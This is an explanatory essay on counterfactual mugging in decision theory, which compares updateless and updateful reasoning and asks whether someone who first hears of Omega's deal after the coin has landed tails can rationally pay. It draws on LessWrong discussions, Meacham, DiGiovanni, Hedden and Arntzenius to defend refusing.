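# Counterfactual mugging when the coin has already landed: can it be rational to pay?

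## The problem and the moment at which it is met

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how agents should choose under uncertainty. A person must decide whether to hand over money for the sake of a larger sum that she could have received only if a coin had landed the other way. Vladimir Nesov introduced the case in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a short post on LessWrong, the web forum that has also hosted much of the later debate. Most writers on the problem agree that someone who hears of the deal before the coin is tossed should bind herself to pay. They disagree about whether she should pay if she first hears of it after the coin has landed against her.

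### The deal

Omega is a being that reliably predicts people's choices and never lies. It tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin, having decided to ask you for $100 if the coin came up tails. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks you for the money. Had the coin come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay on tails. Your answer now affects only whether you lose the $100.

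There are two ways to do the sum, and they disagree. Go back in imagination to just before the toss, and the deal looks like this:

| | Tails (chance 0.5) | Heads (chance 0.5) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| You would pay if asked | −$100 | +$10,000 | $4,950 |
| You would refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The $4,950 is the expected value of paying as calculated before the toss, 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100. Once the coin has landed tails, the $10,000 is no longer possible, and the choice is between losing $100 and losing nothing. Nesov gives both views and then asks whether handing over the money, with "no real benefit from it, only counterfactual benefit", is an example of winning.

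He also ruled out most of the easy ways to avoid the problem. Omega is honest, so you cannot suppose that there was no coin or that the $10,000 was never on offer. The deal is unique and you will never meet Omega again, so you cannot treat the $100 as an investment in your reputation. One commenter's everyday version shows how much it matters that you will never meet Omega again. While you are out, a lottery company brings its last two $100 tickets to your house, one of them worth $10,000. Your friend Bob buys one for you, it loses, and he would like his $100 back. Some readers said at once that they would pay him, but another pointed out that you have a long friendship with Bob to look after and no friendship with Omega.

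Another way to avoid the problem appeals to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. Perhaps another you, in a heads branch, collects the money. Nesov's postscript rules this out by assuming that the coin is deterministic and lands the same way in all but a tiny fraction of the branches, which you do not care about. For practical purposes, nobody anywhere saw heads. The 0.5 in the table therefore measures your uncertainty before the toss rather than anything the coin might really have done.

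Finally, you learned of the game and the result at the same time. With earlier notice, you could have signed a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if you failed to pay Omega, which would have made it rational to pay.

Nesov was not the first to think of a problem with this structure. A comment under his post quotes a 2007 report by the philosopher Kenny Easwaran about Josh von Korff, then a graduate student in physics at Berkeley. In von Korff's story, a traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god each day. The god gives the traveller a gold coin if, and only if, the traveller would have given a beggar a penny. A self-interested traveller who meets the beggar sees no reason to give, though giving is part of the best overall plan. Because these meetings happen every day, giving is easier to defend than it is in a one-time deal. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision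 Theory* (2009) presents another version, in which Omega asks for $1,000, and credits Nesov with inventing the problem independently.

### Policies, priors and updating

A policy is a rule that specifies what to do for each thing you might observe. Here you have a decision to make only when Omega makes its request, so there are two policies to compare, which are the two rows of the table.

A prior is the set of probabilities an agent assigns before a given observation, and to update is to revise them in light of that observation. Before the toss you gave heads and tails 0.5 each. On seeing tails, you move tails to 1 and heads to 0. An updateful agent then chooses the act that is best by these revised probabilities. An updateless agent chooses the act prescribed by the policy that is best by the prior, which it holds fixed whatever it observes. It knows the coin fell tails, but it hands over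 $100 because the policy of paying had the higher expected value when both outcomes were still possible.

Reasoning about policies is not enough by itself to get you to pay. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), a paper that represents decision theories as causal diagrams, distinguishes two changes an agent must make to act as it would ideally have committed itself to act. It has to select a whole decision rule instead of a single act, and it has to stop conditioning on what it has observed. If you make only the first change, you still condition on tails, so the policy of paying is worth −$100 and the policy of refusing is worth nothing, the same as the corresponding acts. The policy of paying is worth $4,950 only if you also set the observation aside.

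Updateless decision theory (UDT) is the family of theories that builds this into the decision rule. It began with Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), where counterfactual mugging is the first worked example. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant summarize its advice as doing "whatever your earlier self would have committed to do".

They also give a card game that they treat as equivalent to counterfactual mugging but that needs no superhuman predictor. Alice draws a card, high or low, and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that it is high. Alice loses p² dollars. Bob does best by stating his honest belief, and he is good at working out how Alice thinks. Alice and Bob play once, and Alice draws low. If she shows the card, she loses nothing. But if she is the kind of player who shows low cards, Bob will infer a high card whenever she shows nothing,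 and she will lose a dollar. Showing low cards therefore costs her 50 cents on average, while never showing costs 25 cents whichever card she draws. When she holds a low card, hiding it means giving up 25 cents for the benefit of a situation she can see she is not in, which is a small version of what Omega asks.

The prior needs more care than the table suggests. Another commenter on Nesov's post invented No-mega, who pays $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. Suppose you meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. The policy of paying is then worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and the policy of refusing p × $10,000, so at Nesov's stakes paying wins only while p is below about 0.33. Other readers replied that the case stipulates Omega's appearance but not No-mega's. That is fair, but it shows that the $4,950 is calculated from the position of someone who already knows about Omega and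 its offer but does not yet know how the coin landed. You were never in that position, because you had not heard of the deal before the toss.

### Why the two standard theories say to refuse

Causal decision theory (CDT) judges acts by what they would cause. Evidential decision theory (EDT) judges them by the outcomes one would expect on learning that one had done them. Christopher Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, writes both with a single formula:

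EU(a) = Σ cr(w : a) × u(w)

Here a is an act, w ranges over the ways the world might be, u(w) is how much the agent values w, and cr(w : a) is the weight the agent gives to w on the supposition that it does a. In EDT, this weight is the conditional probability of w given a. In CDT, it is roughly the probability that w would come about if the agent did a, with everything that a cannot influence held fixed.

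Omega gives you $10,000 only if the coin lands heads, and now that you know it landed tails, you give heads zero probability. A follower of CDT reasons that paying cannot change how the coin landed. A follower of EDT can accept that paying is strong evidence about what Omega predicted, but the prediction would have earned money only on heads, and no evidence about your own character raises the probability of heads from zero. Using the formula, both therefore assign −$100 to paying and $0 to refusing.

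Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) reject both EDT and CDT in *Functional Decision Theory* because they think EDT respects too many correlations between one's act and the world, and CDT too few. Whether or not they are right, an agent who conditions on the coin having landed tails refuses to pay under either theory.

Before the toss, the follower of CDT and the follower of EDT would both commit to paying if Omega had yet to make its prediction. The follower of CDT would commit because doing so causes Omega to predict payment, and the follower of EDT because it is evidence that Omega will. Nesov does not specify when Omega makes its prediction, however, and if it has already done so when they are asked to commit, only the follower of EDT will agree. She still takes committing as strong evidence that Omega foresaw it. The follower of CDT declines because committing can no longer affect the prediction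 and only adds an even chance of losing $100, an expected cost of $50. Meacham makes a similar point about a puzzle in which a predictor fixes the contents of a box before the agent is born, so that being able to bind herself does not help a follower of CDT.

### Three people who hear the same request

Omega's words on tails are the same for everyone. What the listener did earlier is not.

Suppose first that someone hears of the deal on Monday, the day before the toss, and signs the contract. When the coin lands tails, she pays, because paying costs $100 and refusing would now cost her $1,000. She needs no unusual decision theory to justify this, since paying is the better choice even after she takes the result of the toss into account.

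Another person heard nothing on Monday but had been updateless for years. Perhaps someone built her that way, or perhaps she noticed that she would sometimes wish she had committed herself in advance, and resolved to act in every future case as though she had. Julian Stastny (2023), in *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, calls such a resolution a "meta-commitment", useful because one cannot list all the decision problems in advance. When a follower of theory X makes one, the resulting agent is called "Son of X". She pays because Omega's request falls under a resolution she made before the toss.

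The remaining person had no advance notice and had made no resolution. She was an ordinary updateful chooser until Omega spoke. She was "born into" the problem, in Stastny's phrase, meaning that she had no chance to commit or to change her way of deciding before the request. She starts to think about policies and priors only after learning that the coin landed tails, and she then finds the case for updateless reasoning attractive. Can it be rational for this late adopter to pay?

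Readers can easily lose sight of the person who has already lost the toss, because they have not yet met Omega themselves. One of the first commenters on Nesov's post argued that if you want to be the sort of person who does X given Y, "then when Y turns up, you'd better bloody well do X". This was good advice for anyone who might yet meet Omega. The reply was that the scenario offers no even chance, since the coin has been flipped and the listener has lost. The disagreement arose partly because the first comment applied to people who had yet to meet Omega, while the reply was about someone who already had.

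### Two things "becoming updateless" can mean

They may also have been talking about different actions. One way to become updateless is to make a commitment. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, an undated essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, invites readers to make a "great commitment" on the count of three to do, from then on, whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. It recommends committing as soon as possible, before one of the relevant situations arises, and leaves open whether the later acts are themselves rational. One makes such a commitment at a particular time and judges the choice to make it, like any other choice, by what one believes at that time.

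The other way is to accept a standard of choice that refers to an earlier prior. On this standard, the right act is the one prescribed by the best policy, judged by probabilities from before the observation, even if the agent never committed to that policy. Meacham's "cohesive decision theory" is an example. It tells you to do what you would have bound yourself to do given your initial credences, and he says explicitly that it requires no earlier plan or commitment. A commenter on Anthony DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) argued similarly that if you had known about updatelessness at fifteen, you would have resolved to follow it. The commenter called the fact that you didn't a "mistake or historical accident" and asked why you shouldn't act as if you had.

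The usual definitions don't clearly separate making a commitment from accepting a standard. Stastny defines updatelessness as choosing the action "you would have wanted to commit to ex-ante", and "would have wanted" covers a person who never committed to anything. But the first route to updatelessness he examines is an actual commitment, which an agent makes at a particular moment with the beliefs it has then. The ambiguity is harmless for the woman with the contract or the one with the old resolution, since she pays on either reading. It matters for the late adopter. If she is making a commitment, she already assigns heads probability zero when she makes it. If she is accepting a standard, the date on which she accepts it doesn't affect the calculation, but she needs a reason to base her decision about the $100 on a prior she no longer holds.

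## Why adopting updateless reasoning after the flip may give no reason to pay

If becoming updateless means making a commitment, the late adopter has to decide whether to make it while she is still updateful. The strongest case for refusing Omega comes from calculating what she would gain by committing.

### What a commitment to pay is worth

Let h be the probability she gives to heads at the moment she commits. Suppose that she would refuse without the commitment, and that Omega's prediction will match whatever she commits to. Committing then gains her $10,000 with probability h and loses her $100 with probability 1 − h:

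V(h) = 10,000h − 100(1 − h) = 10,100h − 100

This is positive only if h is greater than 1/101, a little under one percent.

| Credence in heads when she commits | Value of committing to pay |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | $4,950 |
| 0.1 | $910 |
| 0.01 | $1 |
| 0 | −$100 |

Each percentage point of credence in heads adds $101 to the expected value of committing, so committing can be worthwhile even after she gets strong evidence of tails. Suppose that before Omega comes to collect, a friend who misreports one flip in fifty tells her that the coin fell tails. Her credence in heads is now 0.02, and committing is still worth $102. She needs no new theory of rationality to justify it, since she is weighing a small chance of a large prize against a probable small loss. But Omega never lies and asks for money only on tails, so its request takes h to zero and puts her in the bottom row.

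A larger prize would not help. If the prize on heads is M dollars, paying has positive expected value only when the probability of heads is above 100/(M + 100). That threshold is just under one half for a prize of $101 and about one in ten thousand for $1 million, but it never reaches zero, however large M gets. Someone who refuses on tails need not be timid or short-sighted about the stakes, because she gives heads a probability of zero and the prize therefore adds nothing to her expected value of paying.

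### A commitment that leaves this coin out

She may still have good reason to favor updateless reasoning. Perhaps she expects other predictors to offer her deals with coins she has not yet seen. She can then choose between a narrow commitment, which covers only flips whose results she has yet to learn, and a wide one, which also covers the flip she has just lost.

If F is the expected gain from covering later flips, then by her present beliefs the narrow commitment is worth F and the wide one is worth F − $100, because the wide one adds only a payment to Omega today. The wide commitment is therefore worth $100 less, however large F is.

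In 2009, a LessWrong reader recommended roughly the narrow course, which was to keep the $100 and then become someone who pays, provided you expect enough similar encounters to make that worthwhile. The same reader restated the puzzle as two programming exercises. In each, you submit a program that prints 0 or 1, and printing 0 has no effect. In the first, printing 1 loses you $100. In the second, printing 1 is equally likely to gain you $10,000 or lose you $100. The best programs for the two exercises differ, which is hardly a paradox. Someone who adopts updateless reasoning after the flip faces the first exercise.

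One reply to this advice was that people cannot rewrite themselves at will, and that Nesov's case rules out later encounters of this kind. Both points are fair, but they only reduce F. If F is zero, she has no reason to make even the narrow commitment, and she would still lose the extra $100 by making the wide one.

The worry would be more serious if she could not commit to paying in later deals without also paying in this one. A person who keeps the money today and plans to start paying tomorrow may find tomorrow that she still refuses. If paying now would strengthen her resolve enough to bring in more than $100 from later deals, then she should pay. But that is an ordinary updateful reason, since she would be paying to influence her own later choices, and it does not apply to Nesov's deal, which is a one-off. The worry also disappears for an agent that can edit its own decision rule exactly,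 because it can adopt a rule that takes effect tomorrow. Omega could read that rule as easily as any other, and would correctly predict that the agent refuses today's request and pays on tomorrow's.

### Does the great commitment reach backwards?

The "great commitment" described earlier, to do from now on whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to, is a useful test of the distinction between narrow and wide. It comes from Elias Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, which calls making it "tautologically good". It is hard to see how it could be a mistake to precommit to acts that it would have been good to precommit to.

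Schmied's examples make this look safe. In one, Omega knows something embarrassing about you and will threaten to publish it only if it predicts that you would pay to keep it secret. If you have already bound yourself to refuse, you never receive the threat. In another, Parfit's hitchhiker, you are dying of thirst in the desert, and Omega will drive you to the city only if it predicts that you will pay $1,000 once you are there. In Schmied's version, the traveller at the cash machine is thankful to have made the great commitment "before I went into the desert".

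The late adopter commits after seeing the coin land, so the phrase "would have been good to have precommitted to" has two possible readings for her. A commitment to pay Omega would have been good judged by her beliefs before the toss, but it is bad judged by her beliefs now. If the great commitment covers coins she has already seen, it requires her to pay, but making it costs her $100 more than the narrow alternative, so it is no longer tautologically good. If it excludes those coins, she may do well to make it, and she can then refuse to pay Omega without breaking it. The great commitment is tautologically good only for someone who makes it while she still holds the beliefs by which she is judging the acts.

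Schmied does want the commitment to cover deals that nobody foresaw. A rival view, the philosopher Will MacAskill's "Global CDT", judges dispositions and rules, as well as acts, by what they would cause. Schmied thinks it fails in counterfactual mugging with a deterministic coin, because an updateful judge who has learned that the coin fell tails gives heads no weight, whether she is judging an act or a whole disposition. On Schmied's account, properly updateless reasoning "evaluates anew" which precommitment would have been correct in each situation. This helps someone who made the great commitment last year and first hears of Omega today, since she need not have imagined the deal in advance. But a person who commits only after Omega has asked would need a further reason to apply the commitment retroactively, and Schmied's advice to commit early does not provide one.

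Schmied also describes the motive for keeping the great commitment as a kind of loyalty to one's past self. That makes sense for the traveller in the desert. But the late adopter's past self never committed to anything, so she could be loyal only to her own guess about what that self would have committed to if asked.

How Schmied classifies paying raises a further difficulty. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* allows that decision theory may be right about which choices are rational, and assigns to "commitment theory" the question of how "we should force our future selves to be irrational". Wei Dai, commenting when the essay appeared on LessWrong, did not want to concede this before ruling out a more elegant conception of rationality, on which one should do the rational thing at all times. Schmied replied that rationality might have two facets, one of which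 people had overlooked. This may be a verbal dispute for most purposes, but it matters to someone who adopts updateless reasoning after the flip. If paying is an irrational act that was worth locking in beforehand, then someone who never locked it in should refuse. She would have reason to pay only if paying were rational in its own right, and that requires the other sense of becoming updateless, in which she accepts a standard.

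### What Son of X takes from X

The idea of Son of X gives the same result by a more general argument. An agent who follows decision theory X and can rewrite her own way of deciding uses X to judge the rules she might adopt, then installs the best one.

The usual illustration is Newcomb's problem. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take both or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and otherwise has left it empty. A follower of CDT takes both, since nothing she does now can change what is inside. But if she learns on Monday that the predictor will examine her on Tuesday, she will want to be someone who takes only the opaque box by then, because that will cause the predictor to put the million in it. If she can rewrite herself on Monday night, she will, and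 the resulting agent is Son of CDT.

Son of CDT's authority comes entirely from CDT's judgement on Monday night. Stastny uses this dependence in *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* to argue that the commitments you acquire by becoming Son of X depend on which ones X would have endorsed when you made the change. If Omega had already approached you with its request by then, becoming Son of X does not justify paying. More generally, Stastny writes that this route to updatelessness "can't justify updatelessness with respect to any facts one starts out knowing".

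The coin is only one such fact. Suppose Omega's prize had depended on whether the first digit of π was even. Almost everyone learns that π begins with 3 long before hearing about decision theory, so almost nobody could become a Son of X who pays in that deal. If the prize depended on the trillionth digit instead, someone who changed her way of deciding before she worked out the digit, or before Omega told her, could bind herself to pay just as she could with a coin. A commenter on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* describes such self-modification as becoming updateless "with respect to the prior you have at the time of the modification", and someone who modifies herself after learning that the coin landed tails has a prior that already gives tails probability 1.

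Some people object that if Son of X decides well, we should be able to explain why without mentioning X, and that a person who had such an explanation would probably stop calling it Son of X. This objection is reasonable, but it does not help someone who adopts Son of X after the flip. On this route, paying could be justified only if X recommended it, and X no longer does once the agent has seen tails.

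Stastny has a reason for starting from X anyway. He was not born an ideal updateless agent, and he wants grounds for acting like one that are not tautological. To act updatelessly is, to a first approximation, to do something that is bad by one's current lights, so he asks what in those lights could recommend it. (He also considers motives that do not depend on when one adopted anything, such as caring about what happens in counterfactual worlds.)

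Stastny's starting point limits what his argument can establish. An updateful chooser who judges her own rule for the case in front of her will always approve of it, because she judges it with the same beliefs that she uses when following it. An agent that was updateless all along could be equally satisfied with its own rule. So the argument gives the updateless agent no reason to think it was mistaken to pay. It shows only that the late adopter cannot get from her current view to paying by steps she already accepts.

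One variation on the problem puts everybody in her position. The toss took place a million years ago, and on heads Omega would have made the sky green. Everyone has seen a blue sky all their life. If the only good reason to pay is that it would once have been worth becoming someone who pays, then nobody has ever had that reason, and nobody should pay. The LessWrong contributor who devised the case in 2010 drew this conclusion but later gave it up, partly because of a doubt about whether people are entitled to reason from the fact that they physically exist.

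The blue sky case also shows that it is vague what counts as knowing a fact beforehand. Until Omega explains the connection, you can't infer anything about the coin from the color of the sky. Suppose you resolved years ago to be updateless, when you knew the sky was blue but had never heard of the deal. It is unclear whether your resolution covers the deal. Stastny's version of the resolution is to act as you would have liked to commit yourself had you known about the decision problem when you made it. If you had known about the deal as well as the color of the sky, you would have worked out at once that the coin fell tails, and you would not have committed to pay. Under a resolution that kept the two pieces of knowledge separate, you might have to pay. This vagueness doesn't matter in Nesov's own version, because the late adopter learns about the deal and the coin together and adopts updateless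 reasoning only afterwards.

### Three orders of events

Whether a Son of X pays depends on when she changed how she makes decisions, when Omega made its prediction, and when she learned how the coin landed. Three possible orders of these events are enough to show the pattern.

| Order of events | Son of EDT | Son of CDT |
|---|---|---|
| She adopts, Omega predicts, she sees the flip | Pays | Pays |
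| Omega predicts, she adopts, she sees the flip | Pays | Refuses |
| She sees the flip, she adopts | Refuses | Refuses |

If she adopts updateless reasoning before Omega predicts, both CDT and EDT favor a commitment to pay. They disagree if Omega has already made the prediction but she has not yet learned how the coin fell. According to Stastny's *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, under Son of EDT her going updateless can still count as evidence of what Omega predicted. Going updateless cannot have caused that prediction, so a follower of CDT who modifies her own reasoning does not commit to paying in this case.

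Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes the same division in Newcomb's problem. If Omega bases its prediction on examining Son of CDT, Son of CDT takes one box. If Omega examined the original CDT agent and worked out what that agent would turn itself into, Son of CDT takes both. The moment of its creation therefore has what Arbital calls "magical significance" for Son of CDT, and any agents it builds inherit the same cutoff. This is the same narrow commitment as before. A CDT agent that rewrites itself at seven in the evening reasons that an Omega who read its code before seven has already filled the box or left it empty. It expects to gain an extra $1,000 by taking both boxes in that case, so it writes its new code to do so.

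Schmied thinks that people hardly need to worry about this, because nobody was predicting them closely enough before they made the commitment for the difference to matter. That may well be true outside thought experiments, but Omega is by stipulation the kind of predictor that Schmied thinks people have not met. Even if Schmied is right, the point addresses only the problem of early predictions, so it does not help the late adopter, whose problem is that she has already seen the coin.

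Once she has seen how the coin landed, neither the time of the prediction nor the dispute between CDT and EDT matters. The time at which the coin landed doesn't matter either. If she had adopted her new way of deciding a week after it landed, she would still have had reason to commit to paying, as long as she didn't yet know the result.

### Choosing a policy when you know the coin fell tails

She might object that she now chooses between policies instead of individual acts, and that paying is plainly the better policy.

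The policy of paying is better only if she evaluates it with beliefs she no longer has. Once she conditions on tails, the policy is worth no more than the act of paying. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* notes that it is somewhat difficult to construct a reasonable problem in which choosing a policy and choosing an act give different results if the agent conditions on her observations in both cases. On this view, it might be most natural to think of every decision theory as ranking decision rules, with some theories taking the observation into account and others leaving it out. If so, switching from acts to policies does not bring the late adopter any closer to paying, because she still needs a reason to leave out her knowledge that the coin landed tails.

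A passage in the same paper may seem to supply that reason. It describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor, which is right 99% of the time, puts a million in the large box if it predicts that you would take only that box on seeing it full. An agent who has never precommitted to anything sees the million. She realizes that she would have liked to precommit to taking one box, and acts as though she had. According to the paper, there is a 99% probability that the predictor will have foreseen this and she will leave a millionaire. Acting as though you had precommitted can therefore work as well as having done so.

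But the 99% is a probability from before she looked. By the time she realizes what she would have liked to do, she can see the million and can have it whether she takes one box or both, so taking only one costs her $1,000. Nobody in this dispute denies that the calculation is a good reason to want to be a person who would reason as she does, but it doesn't settle what she should do in front of a full box. She does at least have the million, probably because she is that kind of person, while the late adopter who pays Omega has no such prize.

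The contrast is sharper with the ordinary Newcomb's problem, where the large box is opaque. Suppose you walk in wishing you had committed yourself to taking one box. You can still take one box, and you will very probably find that the predictor predicted this and that the million is there. You then learn that you were already committed in the only respect that mattered. Counterfactual mugging reverses this. Once you know that the coin fell tails, it would suit you to have been someone who refuses. So you refuse, keep your $100, and learn that you were never committed to paying and that Omega would have given you nothing on heads.

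## Refusing because only present beliefs should guide choice

Some people would refuse to pay Omega no matter how early they had heard of updateless reasoning, unless they had bound themselves to follow it. They think that anyone who is still free to choose should act on what she believes at the time, and a person facing Omega's request believes that the coin landed tails. If they are right, accepting an updateless standard helps the late adopter no more than making a commitment did, because following the standard means paying, and paying is the wrong choice.

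### Which acts are available

Anthony DiGiovanni argues for this view in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, though he gives counterfactual mugging only one sentence. His main subject is anthropics, the study of what people may infer from facts about their own place in the world, and he develops the argument through two bets.

Scientists toss a fair coin on Sunday and offer a woman, Beauty, a bet on which she wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails. Then they put her to sleep. If the coin landed heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it landed tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and she can't tell which day it is. Each time she wakes, they offer her another bet, on which she loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. DiGiovanni leaves a small bonus in the amounts as a variable, which is set to one dollar here.

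Sunday's bet is worth $1.50 to her on average. When she wakes, she may reason that tails produces twice as many wakings as heads, so tails has a probability of two thirds. Because she follows EDT, she also reasons that if she takes the bet now, she takes it at every waking, which earns her $12 on tails. The waking bet is worth (2/3 × $12) − (1/3 × $19), or about $1.67, so she accepts it. But having taken both bets, she loses $2 whichever way the coin fell. Critics conclude that she should give up either EDT or this way of updating.

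DiGiovanni disagrees, arguing that an updateful agent chooses only among the acts available to her. Committing to a policy can be one of those acts, and it makes some later acts unavailable. So if the scientists let Beauty commit herself on Sunday, she should commit to taking only Sunday's bet, because she can see that the bets together are certain to lose money. If they don't let her commit, she still has a decision to make when she wakes, and by her beliefs then, the bet she is offered is a good one. She is no longer in the position she was in on Sunday, and whether she took Sunday's bet doesn't affect what this one is worth.

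He compares this to the claim that people who can commit to a policy for counterfactual mugging should pay, while people "born into" the problem shouldn't. A woman who bound herself irrevocably on Monday has no decision left when Omega asks, but someone who first considers the policy after the coin has landed still has to decide whether to pay.

Refusing Omega is in one way easier to defend than taking Beauty's bets. Beauty ends up poorer whether the coin lands heads or tails, and she could have worked this out on Sunday. Someone who refuses Omega loses no money either way and only misses a prize that she once had an even chance of winning.

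### Committing on Monday, refusing on Tuesday

It can still look inconsistent to say that you would bind yourself to pay if you had the chance, and then refuse because you never had it. DiGiovanni considers an objector who asks in what sense you endorse your updated beliefs if you would commit to acting as though you had never updated. The objector thinks you should use those beliefs in both situations or in neither.

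He replies that the objection relies on a hidden assumption that an agent's act must always be the best, by her beliefs at the time, of all the acts she would have had if she had never committed to anything. An updateful agent need not accept this. She takes the best of the acts that are open to her. Committed and uncommitted agents both follow this rule, but it gives different results because a committed agent has fewer acts open to her.

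I think this is enough to clear the refuser of contradicting herself.

This argument does not address the view that, as a basic principle, choices should be the best according to some prior. DiGiovanni replies that once he has a decision to make, he sees no motivation for deciding as if he were still in the earlier position. He says the world in which the coin landed the other way "simply doesn't exist".

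An updateless agent knows this too. The two sides disagree about whether a world known not to exist can still matter to the choice. DiGiovanni finds maximizing expected value by one's updated beliefs compelling in its own right, and in the comments he cites a principle he calls the "irrelevance of impossible outcomes". He also grants that he can't call someone wrong for being drawn "at bottom" to the opposite principle.

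DiGiovanni gives a similar answer to the commenter who suggested acting as though one had resolved at fifteen to be updateless. A hypothetical predecessor, choosing between plans in ignorance, might have called his present choice a mistake, but "that's just not my perspective". This fairly describes the late adopter, who has no earlier plan to break, but it doesn't settle the disputed question of whether she should take up the predecessor's perspective anyway.

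### Earlier selves as other people

DiGiovanni names a precedent for his approach in academic philosophy, Brian Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality*. Hedden argues that, when we judge rationality, a person's relation to herself at other times is much like her relation to other people. He claims that the attitudes you ought to have at one time don't depend directly on the attitudes you have at other times, and that your beliefs about your own past or future attitudes should play the same role in your thinking as your beliefs about anyone else's.

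One of Hedden's arguments uses a teletransporter that scans and destroys a traveler in New York and builds exact copies of her in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the same person as the traveler. But Hedden says you only need to know what evidence the Los Angeles copy has to work out what she should believe.

Another argument uses a case from Frank Arntzenius. Guardians toss a coin to decide whether you travel to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If you go by sea, they replace your memory of the trip with a false memory of the mountains. If you go by the mountains, you are rightly certain of your route on the way, but once you arrive you should be only 50% confident of it, because you would have the same memory either way. So your earlier knowledge matters only through the traces it has left in your present mind.

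Hedden compares people whose bets at different times guarantee that they lose money to the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In that case, each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if both betray than if neither does. It is natural to say that neither prisoner is irrational, and Hedden says the same of a person's earlier and later selves. He thinks it begs the question to insist that these selves must coordinate when two strangers need not.

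In Omega's case, this means that the late adopter's self from a minute before the toss is something like another person, who would have liked her to pay. She can learn from her earlier self's beliefs, as she can from a weather forecaster's. But people defer to forecasters because forecasters know more than they do, and her earlier self, who had not seen the coin land, knew less than she does now.

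Hedden's paper is about what to believe, and he leaves rational action to other work, so using his view to defend refusing extends his argument. In place of the usual rule for updating, he proposes that your beliefs should come from a single prior that is rational for everyone, conditioned on all your present evidence. An updateless agent could choose her policy by that same prior without conditioning. Her choice would not depend on her past beliefs, so it would respect his ban on direct dependence on past attitudes. Hedden's view undercuts the idea that the late adopter owes something to her former self, but to justify refusing, she still needs DiGiovanni's premise that choices should follow one's updated beliefs.

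### Blaming the lack of a commitment

A different defense of refusal accepts that agents who can't bind themselves sometimes do badly, but denies that this counts against their way of choosing. It comes from *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003), which discusses a puzzle about Eve. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to her one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes in a finite time. She likes apple, but God will expel her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many pieces. Whatever she does about the other pieces, she is better off taking the one in front of her, because a single piece can't turn a finite number into an infinite one. So she takes them all and loses the Garden.

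If Eve could bind herself, she could commit to taking the first million pieces and no more. Merely planning to stop there would not help, because she would have the same reason to take the next piece when it arrived. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that if she can't bind herself, and is sure that taking one piece will not influence her later choices, she is rationally required to take every piece. They write that agents like her suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind".

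To make this easier to accept, they replace Eve with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece on her behalf. Adviser 37 can't influence the others, so he should recommend taking piece 37, and every other adviser should recommend taking his own piece for the same reason. They also deny that a sequence of choices can be irrational when each choice in it is rational. People face decisions one at a time, and a rule about whole sequences would give them no motive at the moment of choosing.

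That does not excuse someone who could have bound herself but didn't. In a related case, Arntzenius and colleagues say that a man was irrational not to form a helpful intention at the start of a game when he could have. By the same reasoning, a woman who heard about Omega's deal on Monday and ignored the contract made her mistake then. The late adopter did not make this mistake, because the late adopter had no earlier chance to commit.

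Meacham generalizes this defense into the Binding Principle, which says that a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. He understands the ability to bind oneself as having extra acts to choose from, rather than as having unusual willpower. This fits DiGiovanni's talk of availability.

In Meacham's discussion, the case closest to Omega's request is Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. A follower of EDT who sees what is in the boxes takes both, and since the predictor expects this, she usually finds only $1,000. Meacham notes that if she could bind herself before looking, she would commit to taking just the large box, and would usually find the million. Under the Binding Principle, EDT is therefore not at fault for leaving her poor when she can't bind herself, and refusing Omega would not be a fault either.

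### Meacham's objection and how a refuser can answer it

Meacham rejects the principle because a problem in which the agent can bind herself has more options, which makes it a different problem. The fact that she would have done well if she could have bound herself doesn't show that a theory advises her well when she can't.

Meacham compares the principle to a common response to another puzzle, in which Death has predicted which of two cities a man will be in tomorrow and will be waiting for him there. A follower of CDT can't settle on a city, because deciding on either one gives him reason to think the other is safer. Some philosophers reply that he could toss a coin that Death can't predict, which would give him an even chance of surviving. But the man in the puzzle has no such coin, and having one would put him in a much better position. Omniscience would also be desirable, Meacham remarks,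 but that doesn't justify what a theory recommends to people who lack it.

He does accept a weaker principle, that a bad result is not a fault in any particular decision rule if no rule could avoid it without the agent binding herself beforehand. But some rules do avoid such results, including his own, which tells an agent to do what she would have bound herself to do.

A defender of refusal has a good answer to part of this. DiGiovanni's argument doesn't depend on the Binding Principle, because DiGiovanni never uses a good result in one problem to excuse a bad result in another. The argument starts from the same observation as Meacham's objection, that having a commitment available changes the problem. If it does, the fact that one should commit on Monday to paying is no evidence that one should pay on Tuesday without having committed. Meacham can't treat the two problems as separate when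 the refuser appeals to binding and then use the verdict in one as a guide to the other, unless he gives a further reason for connecting them.

The refuser can also question whether her choice has a counterintuitive result. On the utilities Meacham gives Eve, she ends up nine units worse off than if she had refused every piece, and she can see this once the offers are over. But the person who refuses Omega on tails keeps her $100. We can call that a bad result only by judging it from before the toss, and she denies that she should judge it from there.

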